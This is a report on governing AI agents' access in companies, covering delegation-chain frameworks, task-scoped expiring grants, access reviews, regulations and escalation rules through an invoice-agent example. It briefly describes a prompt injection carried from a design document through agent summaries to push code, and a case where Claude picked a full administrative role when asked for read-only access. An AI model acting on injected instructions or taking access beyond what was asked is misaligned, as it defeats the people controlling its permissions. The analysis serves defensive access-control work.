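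Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, specify a mechanism in much more detail. Their framework, developed at Huawei, keeps people's existing permissions and adds a live record of who has delegated to whom. An agent may open a document only if someone who may open it has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs. The system checks the record on every request, so removing one link cuts off every agent that depended on it. By contrast, the contents of an ordinary access token stay fixed once a server has issued it.

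Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent gets access under their scheme only if a person has the same access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent, and there is a valid session. The proof assumes conditions on how the organisation's permissions fit together, and the protection works only if every action passes through the checking software. The proof shows that an agent stays within some person's authority, but not that a sub-agent stays within its parent's. They leave a formal treatment of narrowing scope to future work, and note that what counts as narrower differs from field to field.

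The proof doesn't rule out the forged-supplier case either. It requires a person behind each permission, but these can be different people. If a purchasing clerk and a treasury clerk both delegate to the coordinating agent, it can create suppliers on the purchasing clerk's authority and approve payments on the treasury clerk's, although neither clerk is allowed to do both.

Another limit, shown by one of Ibrahim and Li's own examples, is that a malicious instruction can reach an agent with the authority to carry it out. A planning agent uses one sub-agent to read design documents and another to change code. A document contains a malicious instruction to push code to production. The reading agent can't do this because it has only read access, but its summary may carry the instruction back to the planning agent. If the planning agent has already delegated code changes to the other sub-agent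 and tells it to push the code, the request could pass every check. Ibrahim and Li claim protection only where nobody has separately delegated the access needed to push the code. Surapani and colleagues address this weakness by tracking where information came from as well as who delegated authority, and by checking both when an agent uses a tool.

Ibrahim and Li also tested how fast their checks run. They generated 13 sets of artificial permission data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 relations, and ran 1,000 operations on each using OpenFGA, an open-source permissions engine. With agents added, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every set. The mean rose to as much as 2.2 times the mean without agents, so some checks must have been much slower. No AI agents took part in the tests. The results suggest that the checks are fast enough for a company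 to use, but the tests did not measure how many wrong actions they would stop.

The two drafts from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, by Bucci and colleagues and by Bucci and Lu, treat delegated authority as a state that can change while an agent runs. The system should evaluate it again immediately before each action, and normally refuse if it can't reach a clear answer. Bucci and colleagues list four things to establish:

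- whether the authority is still in force
- whether the person behind it can still stand behind the action
- whether the action still serves the original purpose
- whether the delegation chain is valid

For example, a credential that renews itself at 3 a.m. doesn't show that a job from 9 a.m. the previous day should continue.

Purpose may be the hardest of these to check, since no standard exists for recording it in a form that software can verify. Bucci and colleagues favour narrowing authority with ZCAPs and UCANs, two existing kinds of credential whose holders can pass on less authority than they have but never more. Bucci and Lu acknowledge that checking each action may cause delays, and that relying on a central service makes the system less resilient. An agent may also act just as someone revokes its authority, and no design can remove that race entirely.

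Both documents are early drafts. Bucci and colleagues mention a demonstration in April 2026 but give no measurements from it, and they say the layer they describe does not yet exist as a standard.

| Proposal | Limit on a sub-agent | Treatment of combined authority | Implementation and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Only what the sub-task needs | Check the rules as code before deployment | Conceptual, no test reported |
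| Ibrahim and Li | Within the access of a person at the start of the chain | No limit on combining different people's delegations | Proofs, and speed tests on artificial data |
| Bucci and colleagues; Bucci and Lu | Never more than its parent can pass on, plus any permissions of its own | Evaluate active delegations together when the agent acts | A demonstration without published measurements |

None of these gives the manufacturer a ready-made way to enforce separation of duties among its agents. For now, the manufacturer could leave one of the two steps to a person. If only a clerk can add a supplier, and she first confirms that the company exists, the agents can't add and pay a fake supplier by themselves.

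## Permissions limited by task and time

In the accumulation model, people rarely have a reason to remove a surplus permission by hand. A company can instead grant each permission for one task and a fixed period. The permission then expires automatically, and anyone who wants the agent to keep it has to renew it.

### The parts of a grant

A scoped permission has six parts. The manufacturer could write this grant for one night of the invoice agent's work:

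| Part | What it settles | Grant for the night of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Which records the agent may touch | Invoices received on 2 March, and the purchase orders and delivery records they cite |
| Operation | What it may do with them | Read all of them; mark an invoice as ready to pay |
| Limits on amount or arguments | The values it may use | Invoices of up to €10,000; at most 250 marked |
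| Purpose | What the access is for | Matching the invoices of 2 March |
| Duration | When the access starts and ends | 1 a.m. to 5 a.m., or until the run ends if that is sooner |
| Right to delegate | What it may pass on | Read access to delivery records, to one sub-agent |

An argument is a value that the agent supplies when it calls a tool, such as an invoice number or a new status. The last row applies the narrowing rule, since the sub-agent gets only part of the agent's own permissions.

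Many permissions specify little more than a resource and an operation. *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) reproduces a sample policy for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, that lets a program read and write the files in one folder. The policy has no end date and doesn't limit how many files the program can read or write. Some research systems for agents add further limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes Progent, which applies rules to tools and their arguments, and Conleash, which reuses an earlier approval only while the tool and arguments stay within set bounds.

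Software can hardly check the stated purpose, so enforcement has to rely on the other five parts. The purpose helps the manager who approves the grant and anyone who later asks whether the agent still needs it.

The manufacturer would do better to name records and operations that its accounting system recognises than to write rules in terms of consequences, such as "never spend money", and let an AI model work out which tools they cover. Yan built a program that works this out from each tool's name, description and input format. In a test with 120 tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

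### From request to expiry

At 1 a.m. the scheduler, the software that starts the nightly run, sends a request for the grant to a permission service. The service checks the request against the accounts-payable manager's earlier approval of grants of this kind. If the request fits, the service issues a credential that works only for the listed actions and only until 5 a.m. Security staff often call this on-demand issue "just-in-time" access. Between runs, the agent's account can do nothing in the accounting system.

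The scheduler should request permissions, because an agent may ask for too much. Anthropic describes an internal case where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier behind auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action, but a service that issues only pre-approved grants could not have issued that role.

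During the run, the accounting system checks each call against the grant. The agent marks 130 invoices. It also tries to mark one for €18,000, but the system refuses, and a clerk deals with that invoice in the morning. The system would also refuse an edit to a supplier's record, which the clerk role would have allowed. However, the agent could still make a wrong decision within the grant's limits, such as marking a forged invoice for €9,000.

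When the run finishes at 3:20, the scheduler has the service cancel the credential. If the scheduler crashes, the credential expires at 5 a.m. anyway. A copy left in a configuration file would be useless the next day, unlike the token that the coding agent found at PocketOS. The duration needs a margin for longer runs. If the run at the end of the month takes six hours, a credential that lasts four will leave the job unfinished, and the engineer will be tempted to issue one that lasts a year.

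According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of IT and security leaders told Delinea that their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some removed permissions on a schedule or left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. The article gives no sample size, and Delinea benefits from the finding because it sells identity security. But IT leaders should know whether their organisations remove access automatically, so the figure is more believable than a guess about what agents have accessed.

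Revoking a credential may not stop an agent that is already signed in. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session. The accounting system therefore has to close the session too, or recheck the credential at every call.

### Fixed ceilings and rules kept as code

A fixed ceiling like the one Zhang and Zhang propose can also apply to grants. For the invoice agent, the manufacturer could rule out changing a supplier's bank account number and releasing a payment. The permission service would then refuse any grant that included either, even if an engineer requested it to fix an urgent problem.

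Anthropic has built something similar into Claude Code's auto mode. It designed the classifier never to approve "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside site, even if the user asks. An organisation can add its own hard denies. But they stop applying when the user switches to another mode, as does auto mode's suspension of very broad allow rules. The user can also run the command personally. An ordinary deny rule is closer to a fixed ceiling because it applies in every mode.

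The manufacturer can keep its grants and ceilings in a text file and have software apply them to the accounting system. Anyone who wants a change edits the file, and the system shows the old and new lines side by side. If the line "limit: €10,000" becomes "limit: €25,000", the manager can see what she is approving, and the file's history records who approved it and when. If this had been in place in March, when the engineer let the invoice agent edit purchase orders, the manager would have seen a new line before the change took effect.

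This works only if the file matches the system. An administrator can still change a role directly, so the software has to compare the file and the system regularly and undo or report any difference. The reviewer also has to understand the file's lines. AWS has thousands of permissions, and Travis McPeak, then a security engineer at Netflix, told Farrow that even specialists may struggle to work out which ones an application needs. The file also records only settings, so it wouldn't show that the clerk had stopped telephoning suppliers.

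### Expiry and renewal

Suppose the manufacturer grants an agent two new permissions a month, and each expires after 90 days. At most about 6 unrenewed permissions are then live at once. Real grants come in bunches, so the number may go above 6 for a while after a busy month. In the accumulation model, the same rate levelled off at 100 permissions, because each lasted 50 months on average.

Renewal changes the average life. If the company renews a share q of the grants each time they expire, a grant lasts 3/(1 − q) months on average, and the number held tends to 6/(1 − q):

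| Share renewed at each expiry | Permissions the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 94% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit |

A company that renews 94% of its grants every quarter is back at 100, the same as if it had never introduced expiry. The bottom row shows automatic renewal, where every permission has an expiry date, and an auditor can confirm this, but no permission ever ends. To keep the renewal rate, q, low, the company has to require a new request that names a current task, and let the grant lapse if nobody makes one.

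Short grants can hide the same problem. If the scheduler requests an identical grant every night, the agent regains the same authority every night. If someone added permission to make bank account changes to the standard request in June, the agent could still make them in December, even though no grant lasted more than four hours. The company therefore needs to review the standard request periodically, as well as the individual grants.

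Replacing an agent's credential does not end its permissions if the new credential opens the same systems. Replacement does protect the company if someone has stolen the old credential, but SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, reports that 92% of organisations in its survey failed to replace the credentials of non-human identities every 90 days.

### Removing permissions that nobody uses

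Software can also remove permissions that go unused. Farrow's interview describes how Netflix did this with its applications in Amazon's cloud. Each new application received a role with a default set of mostly harmless permissions, and the security team reviewed any request for something unusual or dangerous. AWS recorded which permissions the application used, and after a set time a tool called Repokid removed the rest from the role. Developers who needed a permission back could get it after a quick conversation, because Repokid would remove it again if they didn't use it. An application that nobody used any more ended up with no permissions.

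Netflix excluded applications that needed a permission only rarely, and its engineers could restore an earlier set of permissions by pressing a button. McPeak gives no figures for how many permissions Repokid removed or how often it broke something. He says the method eventually produces perfect least privilege because an application keeps only the permissions it has used, but this equates use with need. If the invoice agent changes bank account numbers every month without approval, a tool like Repokid will keep the permission because the agent uses it.

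Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, measured how well past use of permissions predicts later needs. They used 16 months of logs from a software company, covering 4.7 million actions by 38 people in Amazon's cloud. Their program wrote rules from one period's log. They then checked the next period for permissions that people needed but the rules denied, and for permissions that the rules granted but nobody used. Using logs from further back generally reduced wrongful denials but left more unused permissions.

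The best method used details such as the user's location and software, as well as records of who had done what. With 30 days of logs, it granted more of the permissions people later needed than a simpler method did with 120 days. The tests used old logs, so nobody lost access or had to ask for it back.

One month of use is a poor guide to what people will need. In the same data, the average active user performed about 66 different actions in the first month but 168 over all 16 months. Sanders and Yue left out non-human accounts because their behaviour was so consistent that accurate rules could come straight from the logs. This suggests that such rules could also work for an agent that does the same job every night. An agent that chooses its own steps may behave more like a person, but the logs, which begin in 2017, aren't enough to tell whether it does.

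Phones and browsers remove permissions on a far larger scale. Android resets an app's permissions, such as access to the camera and location, if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. Google (2021) extended this to older versions of Android from December 2021, a change The Register (2021) expected to affect about 2 billion devices. Google exempted some apps, such as those that administer the device, because the reset might cause problems. The rollout shows that people can live with automatic removal, but not how much misuse it has prevented. A similar reset also wouldn't remove unused permissions from an agent that runs every night, since it applies only when the whole app is idle.

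Google's Chrome browser removes a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user hardly ever responds. *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* (Agarwal) reports that Google's test of this feature showed a "significant reduction in notification overload" and only a minimal change in the total number of clicks, but it gives no exact figures. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports more than 7 billion fewer notifications a day on Android in 2026, but that is the combined effect of several measures, including limits on how fast sites can send messages.

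The Chrome test suggests that people miss little when software removes what they don't use, at least where they can restore it quickly. But a permission missing during the year-end accounts might do lasting harm, which a missed notification usually doesn't.

### An experiment with user-written rules

A permission system also depends on the people who write its rules. Yan compared three ways for people without a professional software background to control an AI assistant. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States each supervised the same simulated day, with no real accounts or money. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans, in 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven overreached, for instance by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

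One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. The last group wrote a policy before the day began, with a separate rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written policy |
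|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The policies gave the weakest protection. They required fewer decisions than approving every action, but the time saved was not statistically reliable once the time spent writing the rules was included. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

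Yan at first assigned people to the groups at random. Exclusions left only 16 people in the policy group, and Yan then recruited more for that group alone. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 94 people in the first sample, where the policies blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automated review (4.4 to 33.5). With all 113 people, the differences were 20.1 and 14.5 points, and only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

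Even the first sample may not be perfectly balanced. If each group was equally likely, a split of 34, 44 and 16 would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules, in which case those who finished may have differed from the other groups.

Most of the rules postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the script was an overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants set one. Keeping the choice open was understandable, because participants couldn't know what would come up during the day.

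When the software asked about an overreaching action, participants approved it 40.3% of the time in the group that approved everything, 46.1% with automated review and 66.8% in the policy group. These rates don't establish whether writing rules makes people less careful, because the software asked the first two groups about all seven overreaching actions but asked policy-group participants only about those for which their own rule was "ask".

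Suppose ten people have to decide about the lounge pass and four would approve it, so the approval rate is 40%. If three of the six who would refuse have already set a "never" rule, the software asks only the other seven. Four of them approve, so the rate rises to 57% even though nobody has changed their mind.

This selection can't explain the difference in overall protection, because the shares of overreach blocked include the actions that "never" rules stopped. Something about the policy design as a whole led to more overreach. People may have felt safer once they had written rules, or assumed that a request their rules hadn't stopped was probably fine. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since the groups differed in several ways. The comparison with automated review is also limited, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to a person. It referred all seven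 overreaching actions, so people made the final decision on each. A reviewer that could block actions by itself might have done better.

The participants wrote four broad rules in a few minutes for an imaginary day. An engineer who writes rules for the invoice agent knows the accounting system, can study earlier runs and can set limits by supplier or amount, so the experiment doesn't show that specialists' rules fail. It does suggest checking any policy by counting how many of its rules settle a decision in advance. A rule such as "ask a clerk before changing a bank account" leaves the decision to the clerk, so its value depends on how carefully the clerk checks each request.

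Specialists seem to have a different weakness. They make decisions, but often grant more permissions than necessary. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions that developers had defined for 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only on demand, with the permissions the applications needed. It found surplus permissions in 47.7% of the applications, and 18.8% had an unnecessary ability to gain further privileges. McPeak blames incentives. Developers are rewarded for shipping products, so they save time by writing rules with wildcards, which cover everything of a given type.

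### Unforeseen needs

The main objection to scoped permissions is that nobody can list an agent's needs in advance. McPeak argues that listing them becomes impractical as applications grow more complex and change faster, and that a central gatekeeper would slow everyone down. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, write that such policies are always imperfect. A company has to balance the risk of granting too much against the effort of correcting grants that are too small.

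A company doesn't need a perfect forecast to strike that balance. Let q be the chance that the agent will need a permission during the grant, D the cost of the delay if it has to wait for it, and H the expected harm from holding it. It makes sense to include the permission in advance if

q × D > H.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the invoice agent will need to read a supplier's contract, and waiting for permission would cost €40. Granting the permission in advance saves €12 on average. If it also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak costing €20,000, the expected harm is €2, so the agent should have the permission from the start. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent will need to change a bank account number. Granting that permission in advance saves €2 on average, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €80,000 is an expected harm of €80, so the agent should have to ask for it when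 needed.

The numbers are invented, but the method shows where foresight matters. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter limits for actions that people can't undo, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. The manufacturer can be fairly generous with drafts and most purchasing records, and strict with anything that moves money. Read access can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can recall payroll data once an agent has sent it outside the company. If a fast service can give the agent a missing permission in minutes, D in the formula is small, and the company loses little by starting with a narrow grant.

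### Slow work and bypassed limits

If getting a permission takes days, people will look for a way round the limits. In a survey reported by Help Net Security, 76% of employees said they had bypassed approval at least once to use AI tools on work systems, although most knew they needed it. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea found that 90% of organisations pressed their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects. The 76% figure doesn't show that the official process was slow or its limits too tight, but stricter rules alone seem unlikely to reduce it.

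Some companies now rely on a classifier instead of narrow, hand-written rules. Anthropic says that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands. Anthropic also says that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes for review. This may partly reflect time saved on approvals, but the people who adopted auto mode may also have been the busiest users. Companies that use a classifier this way gain speed but give up a written statement of what the agent may do.

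The Netflix approach keeps the written limits and reduces the waiting. Developers got the common permissions immediately, and the security team spent its time on the unusual ones. The manufacturer could similarly let software issue any grant within the class the manager has approved and send her only the other requests. It should also measure how long those requests take. If a clerk has to wait two days for the agent to get access to one supplier's contracts, she may let it sign in with her own account instead, and the agent will then have all the permissions of her role.

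## Periodic review of permissions

An access review is a scheduled check in which someone confirms or removes each permission an identity holds. Companies use these reviews to find surplus permissions that expiry dates don't remove. A company may exempt the permissions an agent needs all year from expiry, and a nightly request can renew an unnecessary permission for months.

### What a review compares

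A list of an agent's permissions shows what the agent may do, but not whether it should. The reviewer also needs the signed requests and a log of the agent's actions. Let G be the actions its permissions allow, A the approved actions and U the actions it has performed recently. Two comparisons then give her something to work on:

- G \ A contains what the agent may do without approval.
- G \ U contains what it may do but has not done.

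A permission is usually easiest to remove when nobody approved it and the agent has not used it. If the agent has been using a permission that nobody approved, the reviewer should find out how that began.

Suppose the manufacturer still relies on standing permissions and reviews the invoice agent in January, a year after launch. The accounts-payable manager and an engineer go through its permissions with the log for the past 90 days:

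| Permission | Approved | Used in the past 90 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records | Yes | Every night | Keep |
| Mark an invoice as ready to pay | Yes | Every night | Narrow: never a second invoice with the same supplier and number |
| Edit purchase orders | Yes, since September | 14 times, always to correct a description | Narrow: descriptions only, not prices or quantities |
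| Change suppliers' bank account numbers | No | 6 times | Remove |
| Issue credit notes | No | Never | Remove |

The agent can issue credit notes because the manufacturer added that permission to the clerk role. To remove it without affecting the clerks, the engineer has to give the agent its own role. The agent has changed bank account numbers six times, but matching invoices doesn't require this, and a clerk can easily take over two changes a month. Afterwards the manager signs a new request listing the remaining permissions, so that the approval matches the settings again.

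She also has to consider facts that aren't in the list of permissions. The agent's purpose hasn't changed since launch, but its owner has moved to another team, so she asks for a new owner. The supplier replaced the underlying model in October, and her original request doesn't mention models, so she has the engineer run a batch of old invoices through the agent before she renews her approval. She narrows the agent's permission to mark invoices as ready to pay because in November it marked two copies of the same invoice.

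The manager still has to test the clerk's telephone checks separately. Also, a list of one agent's permissions doesn't show what the agent could get done by calling other agents.

### Which rules cover AI agents

Most rules on access reviews were designed for employees' accounts, so how they apply to AI agents depends on how they treat accounts that software uses.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* contains two controls that cover periodic review. AC-2 calls for an organisation to review its accounts, which may include service accounts, for compliance with its own account-management requirements. AC-6(7) calls for it to review the privileges of chosen "roles or classes of users", confirm that they still need them, and reassign or remove privileges where necessary. The organisation decides how often to do both reviews. It could leave agents out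 of the second, but that would be hard to defend because AC-6(7) is part of the least-privilege control, which also covers processes that act on behalf of users.

Under another NIST control, organisations disable accounts after a set period of inactivity, but this would never affect an invoice agent that runs every night. NIST plans adapted sets of controls, called overlays, for single agents and for systems of several agents. As of October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), has only one overlay text, an outline for predictive AI.

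The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies that the state licenses to review all "user access privileges" at least once a year and to remove or disable access that is no longer necessary. It defines an authorized user as an "employee, contractor, agent or other person", but "agent" here means an individual or a firm, not software. The regulation mentions service accounts where it requires companies to limit privileged accounts, which can, for example, add other accounts or change a system's configuration, but it doesn't mention them in the annual review clause. On a narrow reading, a bank could leave an AI invoice agent with its own account out of the review, though a cautious bank would include it.

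The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, draws the clearest distinction between reviews of user accounts and reviews of application and system accounts. Organisations that handle payment-card data must review all user accounts at least every six months, and management must acknowledge that the access is still appropriate. This requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025. A separate requirement, reproduced in WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, covers application and system accounts, and the organisation sets the frequency of this review through its own risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms Abbreviations and Acronyms* (2025) defines application and system accounts as those that execute processes or perform tasks, which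 fits an AI agent's account well.

| Rule | Minimum frequency | Coverage of software accounts |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | The organisation decides | Yes |
| NIST AC-6(7) | The organisation decides | Only if the organisation includes them |
| New York, section 500.7 | Once a year | The review clause doesn't mention them |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | Every six months | No, user accounts only |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | The organisation decides | Yes |

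Under PCI DSS, how often someone reviews an agent's permissions depends on which account the agent uses. If it signs in with a clerk's account, that account comes up for review every six months, but the reviewer will probably compare its permissions with the clerk's job rather than the agent's. If the agent has its own account, the reviewer can compare the permissions with the agent's job, but the company could decide to review them only once a year.

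### What companies report doing

The security vendor Cequence commissioned the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) to survey 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. TechInformed reports that 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. The rest, about 29%, rarely or never reviewed broad access, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

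Cequence presents the gap between 94% and 33% as proof of misplaced confidence. The 94% is less striking than it looks, since 48.5% were very confident, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Some respondents may also have trusted their periodic reviews to remove whatever access the agents didn't need. But only 6% of respondents were not confident, so at least 23% must have been confident even though their organisation rarely or never reviewed its agents' broad access.

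In the same survey, only 34% of organisations evaluated whether an agent was authorised to act when it attempted an action, while 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on the agent's standing permissions. The report recommends controlling agents as they act, and Cequence sells software that does this. The report also argues that the gap between the permissions agents have and those they need widens over time and leads to out-of-scope actions, which 65% of organisations reported. A single survey can't establish either claim, but it does suggest that many organisations depend on periodic reviews, so it matters how much those reviews catch.

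### How long a surplus permission survives

If a company has 200 agents with 40 permissions each, and a reviewer needs two minutes per permission, one round of review takes 200 × 40 × 2 = 16,000 minutes, or about 267 hours. Four rounds a year take about 1,067 hours, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. If the company allows only 11 hours for a round, reviewers have about five seconds per permission.

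Let T be the number of months between reviews and d the chance that a review catches a given surplus permission. If a permission can become surplus at any time, it waits T/2 months on average for the first review. It takes 1/d reviews on average to catch it, so it survives another 1/d − 1 intervals after the first review. Its average life as a surplus permission is therefore

T/2 + (1/d − 1) × T = T × (1/d − 1/2).

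If reviewers catch half of the surplus permissions at each quarterly review, a surplus permission survives for 4.5 months on average. If the company switches to monthly reviews and reviewers catch only 10% each time, the average rises to 9.5 months. Surplus permissions last longer after the switch unless reviewers still catch at least 20% of them at each review.

More frequent reviews may well catch less if the company doesn't allow more time for them. The following schedules all take 1,067 hours a year, with invented values of d:

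| Reviews | Time per permission | Chance of catching a surplus permission (d) | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8 minutes | 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| Quarterly | 2 minutes | 0.5 | 4.5 months |
| Monthly | 40 seconds | 0.1 | 9.5 months |

On these numbers, even a careful yearly review does better than a hurried monthly one. If each agent gains one surplus permission a month, the company will have about 900 surplus permissions at any time under the quarterly schedule and about 1,900 under the monthly one.

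The formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the permission. But a reviewer who didn't understand a permission's name in March probably won't understand it in June either. If reviewers always catch one half of the surplus permissions and always miss the other, d is 0.5 on average, but the missed half is never removed.

### Rubber-stamping

A reviewer who confirms permissions without judging them is rubber-stamping, and her d is close to zero. Research on employees' access suggests this is a common problem. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, by Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, reports that organisations tend to give people too much access so that work runs smoothly, and that reviewers then revoke very little of it. The paper attributes this to reviews being hard to use. Two of its four authors work for Nexis, which sells software for managing access, so they have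 an interest in that explanation.

Cyera found that even active workers left 83% of their permissions unused over 90 days, so a low rate of removal is unlikely to mean that employees need nearly everything they have. Reviewers may be careless, but they may also keep permissions they doubt because they fear blame.

An earlier interview study, *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), found that reviewers struggled with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. It concluded that reviewers need to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of that access. The researchers designed an interface called AuthzMap to meet these needs and compared it with two existing methods. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a post by their laboratory, LERSSE, reports that the interface made reviews more efficient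 in most scenarios. Faster reviews would reduce the 267 hours but wouldn't necessarily catch more problems.

Both papers are about employees, and agents are probably harder to review. A manager usually knows roughly what a clerk does, but may not know why an agent needs to call a particular function of the accounting system. The trade publication SC Media describes managers who have to review permissions for agents they neither requested nor understand. It adds that security teams can assess how far an agent's access reaches but can't tell whether the business needs that access. SC Media offers no data on how common this is, but the problem is a good reason for the manager and the engineer to review the invoice agent together.

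A company can measure rubber-stamping. Before a review, it could add 20 harmless permissions that no agent needs, such as read access to empty folders, and count how many the reviewers remove. If they remove four, d, the share of unneeded permissions that reviewers remove, is about 0.2, though with so few planted permissions the true figure could be from about 0.06 to 0.44.

### Removal unless renewed

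Companies can also make permissions expire unless someone renews them. If a manager ignores the review, the agent then loses access instead of keeping it. Baumer and colleagues consider gentler changes, called nudges, such as presetting the reviewer's choice. For example, the form could preselect "remove" for any permission the agent hasn't used, and the reviewer would have to change the selection to keep the permission.

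Governments use forced renewal in sunset laws, which end an agency or programme on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Such a law forces a vote on a question the legislature might otherwise never raise, but legislators can still renew everything without careful thought. A manager can likewise click "renew all" in an access review without considering each permission.

Removal by default also introduces a new error, the loss of permissions that agents need. If 7,200 of the company's 8,000 permissions are necessary and managers forget to renew 10% of those, 720 permissions lapse and some agents stop working. Forgotten renewals are likely where nobody is clearly responsible for an agent. In a survey reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. A company that removes permissions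 by default therefore needs to find each agent's owner first, warn them before the deadline and restore missing permissions quickly.

### Evidence of use and reviews after a change

A reviewer can judge a permission more easily if she can see when the agent last used it. Usage records also save time. If half of the 8,000 permissions have gone unused for 90 days and the company handles those in batches, reviewers only have to check the other 4,000 individually, which takes about 133 hours at two minutes per permission. But many companies lack such records. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of what a specific agent had done in the previous 30 days, and 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents.

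A company can also review an agent's permissions whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or owner. PCI DSS recommends rechecking employees' access when they change roles, because they typically no longer need their old permissions. Changes to an agent also leave it with permissions it no longer needs. For example, when the invoice agent gets a tool that fetches delivery records directly, it may no longer need access to the email archive where it used to look for them.

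Suppose a change makes a permission unnecessary, and a review a week later has a 50% chance of catching it. If that review misses it, quarterly reviews with the same chance of catching it take another 4.5 months on average. The permission therefore remains for an average of about 0.25 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.5 months, compared with 4.5 months under quarterly reviews alone. Each extra review takes 80 minutes for an agent with 40 permissions. With two changes per agent per year, the extra work for 200 agents is about 533 hours a year, or less if reviewers check only the permissions affected by the change.

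This works only if the company learns of the change, and a supplier may update a model without drawing attention to it. Some permissions also become unnecessary without any event, for instance when clerks gradually stop asking the agent for a certain report. Scheduled reviews are still needed to catch these cases.

### Sampling by an independent auditor

Reviewers are poorly placed to judge their own reviews. New York requires the largest companies under its regulation to conduct independent audits of their cybersecurity programmes. The auditors may be employees, but they must be free to decide without influence from the company's managers. NIST similarly recommends that staff who administer access not also administer audits.

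An audit limited to paperwork can miss rubber-stamping. For the six-monthly review of user accounts, PCI DSS requires an assessor to interview managers and examine the documented results. This can show that managers completed the review, but not how many surplus permissions they overlooked. The auditor can estimate that number by properly examining a random sample of the permissions the managers kept.

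Suppose reviewers removed 160 of the 8,000 permissions, all of them surplus, and kept 7,840. An auditor picks 100 of those kept at random and spends ten minutes on each, which takes about 17 hours. If 12 turn out to be surplus, the reviewers probably kept about 940 surplus permissions. They caught 160 out of about 1,100, so d is roughly 0.15, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.24 given the sample size. At 0.15, a surplus permission would survive quarterly reviews for about a year and a half on average, even if every manager had signed on time.

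## Escalation rules and the raising or lowering of autonomy

An escalation rule applies while the agent is working, whereas an access review may find a surplus permission months after it appeared. The rule sets out which actions the agent must refer to someone else, to whom, and what happens if no answer comes. A company can raise or lower the agent's autonomy by changing the rule.

### The parts of a rule

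A complete rule has a trigger, a recipient, the information the recipient gets, a deadline, and a default for when nobody answers. The manufacturer could write these three for its invoice agent:

| Part | Large invoice | New bank account | Repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A matching invoice is for more than €10,000 | An invoice shows a different bank account from the one on file | The accounting system refuses three of the agent's calls in one run |
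| Recipient | The clerk on duty, then the accounts-payable manager | A clerk trained to verify accounts, then the manager | The engineer on call |
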